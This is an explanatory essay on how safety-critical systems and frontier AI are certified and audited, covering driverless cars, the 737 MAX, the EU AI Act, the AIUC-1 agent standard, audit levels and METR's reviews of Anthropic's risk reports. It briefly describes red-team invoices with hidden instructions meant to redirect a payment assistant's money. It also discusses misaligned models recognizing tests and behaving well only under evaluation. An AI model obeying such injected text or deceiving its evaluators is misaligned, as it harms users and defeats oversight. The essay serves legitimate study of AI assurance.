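Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft global regulation's "center of gravity". The safety case for a car that changes lanes on freeways might claim that the car always notices a motorcycle coming up from behind. The evidence could be thousands of simulated approaches, plus enough track tests to show that the simulated sensors behave like the real ones. An authority that doubts the claim can ask for a demonstration, an audit or more tests. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer could count how often motorcyclists behind them brake hard. If that happens more often than the safety case assumed, the manufacturer needs to revise the argument.

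Older vehicle rules rely more on tests with pass marks. These work well for brakes, because a car that stops within the required distance on a test track will do about the same on a similar road elsewhere. A fixed set of driving scenarios would be much weaker evidence, because manufacturers could tune their software to those scenarios and real traffic would produce others. Testing against a pass mark for fatal crashes before sale is also impractical, because it would take too many miles. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the automated driving rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

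This flexibility makes approvals less predictable. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* says that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, which leaves room for judgment. Two authorities could disagree about the same safety case, and a manufacturer could take a weak case to the more lenient one. A November 2026 guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) is meant to help authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently.

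A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An assessor therefore has to look for reasons the argument might be wrong, as well as check that a document supports each claim.

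### Aviation's unfinished rules for machine learning

Aviation authorities approve conventional flight software largely by checking how its makers developed it. Under DO-178C, the standard most makers follow, engineers trace the code to written requirements. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program extends the landing gear only when the lever is down and the speed is below a limit, the tests must show that changing either the lever position or the speed alone can change whether the gear extends.

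These checks reveal little about a neural network. Its code is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single test can run nearly all of it, and nobody can trace a learned weight to a written requirement.

Regulators are still writing rules to fill this gap. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and a second proposal will apply the first one's general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its concept paper, which is not binding, to advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent.

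As of November 2026, SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, were also still writing a joint standard for developing airborne AI, according to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*. Until such rules exist, a maker that wants to put a learned system in an aircraft must agree on special conditions with the authority case by case.

Grosvenor and colleagues find that guidance from aviation, space and nuclear authorities converges on a pattern in which an independent monitor checks the learned component against hard limits, much as in a Simplex design, and a person can override it. They are promoting a product built on this pattern, which gives them a reason to see agreement. Still, the pattern is attractive to certifiers because they can apply established methods to the monitor.

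### The Boeing 737 MAX

Established methods can also fail if the authority doesn't know what it is approving. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

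The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, after delegating much of the review to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased the maximum horizontal stabilizer movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials did not learn of these changes. One FAA group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals because it knew only about the earlier version.

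Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic, as the US House transportation committee revealed in its final report (2020).

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On the Lion Air flight, they differed by about 21 degrees, so this check would have stopped MCAS from acting. The new version also activates only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

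A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and bars the agency from delegating findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

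These reforms concern the design, but approving a design does not ensure that every aircraft is built to match it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not require an outside assessor for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. By the traditional standard, this is a maker's declaration rather than a certificate, because no independent body made the assessment.

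Some biometric systems are an exception. Their providers must have them assessed by a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated for this work, unless they have fully applied the official European standards or specifications. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval procedure, which often involves a notified body. Cars and aircraft remain mostly under their own safety laws, so the UN rules and EASA's proposals matter more for them than the Act's procedure.

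Self-assessment avoids a long wait for scarce experts, and regulators can still demand the documents later. But if a provider has misjudged its hiring software, a rejected applicant may be the first outsider to discover the mistake.

### AIUC-1 and the accountants

Businesses that buy AI agents want assurance sooner than regulators can provide it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, and also arranges insurance for them. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a structured audit combined with adversarial testing, covering data privacy, security, safety, reliability and risks to society. For a payment assistant, an auditor might check who can change the spending cap, while testers send the assistant invoices with hidden instructions to redirect the money.

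Schellman was the first firm authorized to audit against the standard. Sensiba has provisional accreditation while it completes a witness audit, in which an assessor observes the auditor at work. AIUC itself accredits these firms, whereas separate accreditation bodies oversee the companies that certify against ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

Companies have several reasons to join. KPMG, whose own agent system is now certified, places itself alongside Cursor, Harvey and other AI companies, and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 mark on their entries in its public registry.

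Bramwell (2026) reported on October 19, 2026, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that AIUC had partnered with a more established body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), to offer an assurance certification. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how a service company protects its customers' data. Its experience with rules on evidence and auditor independence could help AIUC-1, whose authority has so far come mainly from AIUC.

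An AIUC-1 certificate can give a bank evidence that an outside firm examined the assistant's controls and that testers tried to break them, but not that the assistant sent $200 to the right plumber. Claims data from AIUC's insurance business could eventually help show how much the certificate is worth by showing whether certified agents cause smaller losses than others.

### Four levels of assurance

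An agent also depends on the company that develops its underlying model, and an auditor can examine that company in more or less depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI assurance levels to show how deep an audit went. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
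| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Deliberate concealment, or practices that differ from the documents |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, safety cases and interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs or sophisticated fraud |
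| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

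At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers receive. Sampling can catch carelessness but may miss a few false results. Suppose a company has misreported 2 of its 40 tests and the auditor repeats 8 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the false results is

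1 − (32 × 31) / (40 × 39) ≈ 36 percent

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 if investment started soon.

The paper also argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a test of a public model reveals nothing about a more capable one used only internally, or about whether managers ignore bad results. The argument is sound, but many contributors have an interest in more auditing because they work for organizations that evaluate AI or, in AIUC's case, sell assurance.

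### Audit duties and deadlines

Illinois has the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

According to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to a voluntary federal deadline of December 31, 2026, for hiring outside auditors. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may have to start without them.

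Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's pledge as a promise to work with external "auditors or evaluators". A traditional auditor checks a company against requirements set in advance, while an evaluator may have to decide what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies don't make standardized claims about this risk that an outsider could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure it.

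### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to work under these conditions when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, considered whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. The risk report covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, including one it had not released.

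Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a safety case. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models the report covers, and tests of how those models behave. Anthropic judges that each line alone supports only a weaker conclusion, such as "somewhat unlikely".

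Combining weaker evidence this way is reasonable if the lines of evidence are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a misaligned model had an even chance of escaping notice in each of four checks. It would have a 1 in 16 chance of escaping all four if the checks were independent, but the chance could be as high as 1 in 2 if they shared a weakness. For example, the model might recognize all four as tests and behave well during them. Anthropic acknowledges that such behavior may be more common than it believes.

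Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and that reassurance will weaken as models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

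The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Because they did not test the models for the review, they had less information than a level 1 auditor would. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had once before agreed with an Anthropic conclusion but not with the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the claim on the original report's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate the research.

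In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions.

On November 5, METR published two assessments based on extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other AI developers. Access to internal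 data made METR's opinion better informed, but the redactions left outsiders less able to check the reasoning behind it.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to avoid upsetting them. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent. A critical report could therefore put both Accenture's evaluation contract and its wider business relationship with Anthropic at risk.

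Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators with equity in the company they evaluate. Outsiders will also have little basis for judging Accenture's reports, because no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but was not yet available. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found questions about the field's independence as well as doubts about its science.

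An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked could make their reports more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much payment alone mattered. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model.

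Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for auditors at higher levels of assurance. At level 2, auditors would need income from other clients and would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the one Congress created for auditors of public companies in 2002, after the Enron scandal.

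### When an update overtakes the certificate

METR published its October review 97 days after the date that Anthropic's report covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. The review was still a useful check on Anthropic's methods, but it was weaker evidence about the models people were using.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a payment assistant, the certificate could include fingerprints of the approved model and its configuration. The bank's software could then refuse payments from any other version. But if the company released six versions a year and needed a new level 1 audit for each, it would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year.

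Approving the update process may be cheaper than approving each update. Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning after its release, however, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. For example, the maker of a payment assistant might commit to training it on new invoice layouts every month and releasing each new version only if it passes a fixed test. The UN driving rules take a related approach by requiring an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

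A body that approves a process has to trust people to follow it. Boeing had procedures for telling the FAA about design changes, but officials continued to assess a weaker version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, than the one in the aircraft.

### Approval and legal liability

A company can still be liable for harm caused by an approved product. Under US vehicle safety law, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from ordinary liability claims. FAA approval did not protect Boeing either. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the agency, and it later accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight.

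Some approvals give manufacturers more protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims about its safety. The ruling depended on a federal law that stops states from adding their own requirements for such devices, so it does not apply to every approved product.

The EU's new product liability rules count software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. If a product violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question, courts will presume that it was defective. Meeting the requirements does not create a presumption that the product was free of defects. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

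Certifiers can themselves be sued. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited PIP eight times in ten years, always with notice, and never examined its business records. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine such records, but must act if it has evidence that a device might not comply. A certifier that investigates less is less likely to find such evidence.
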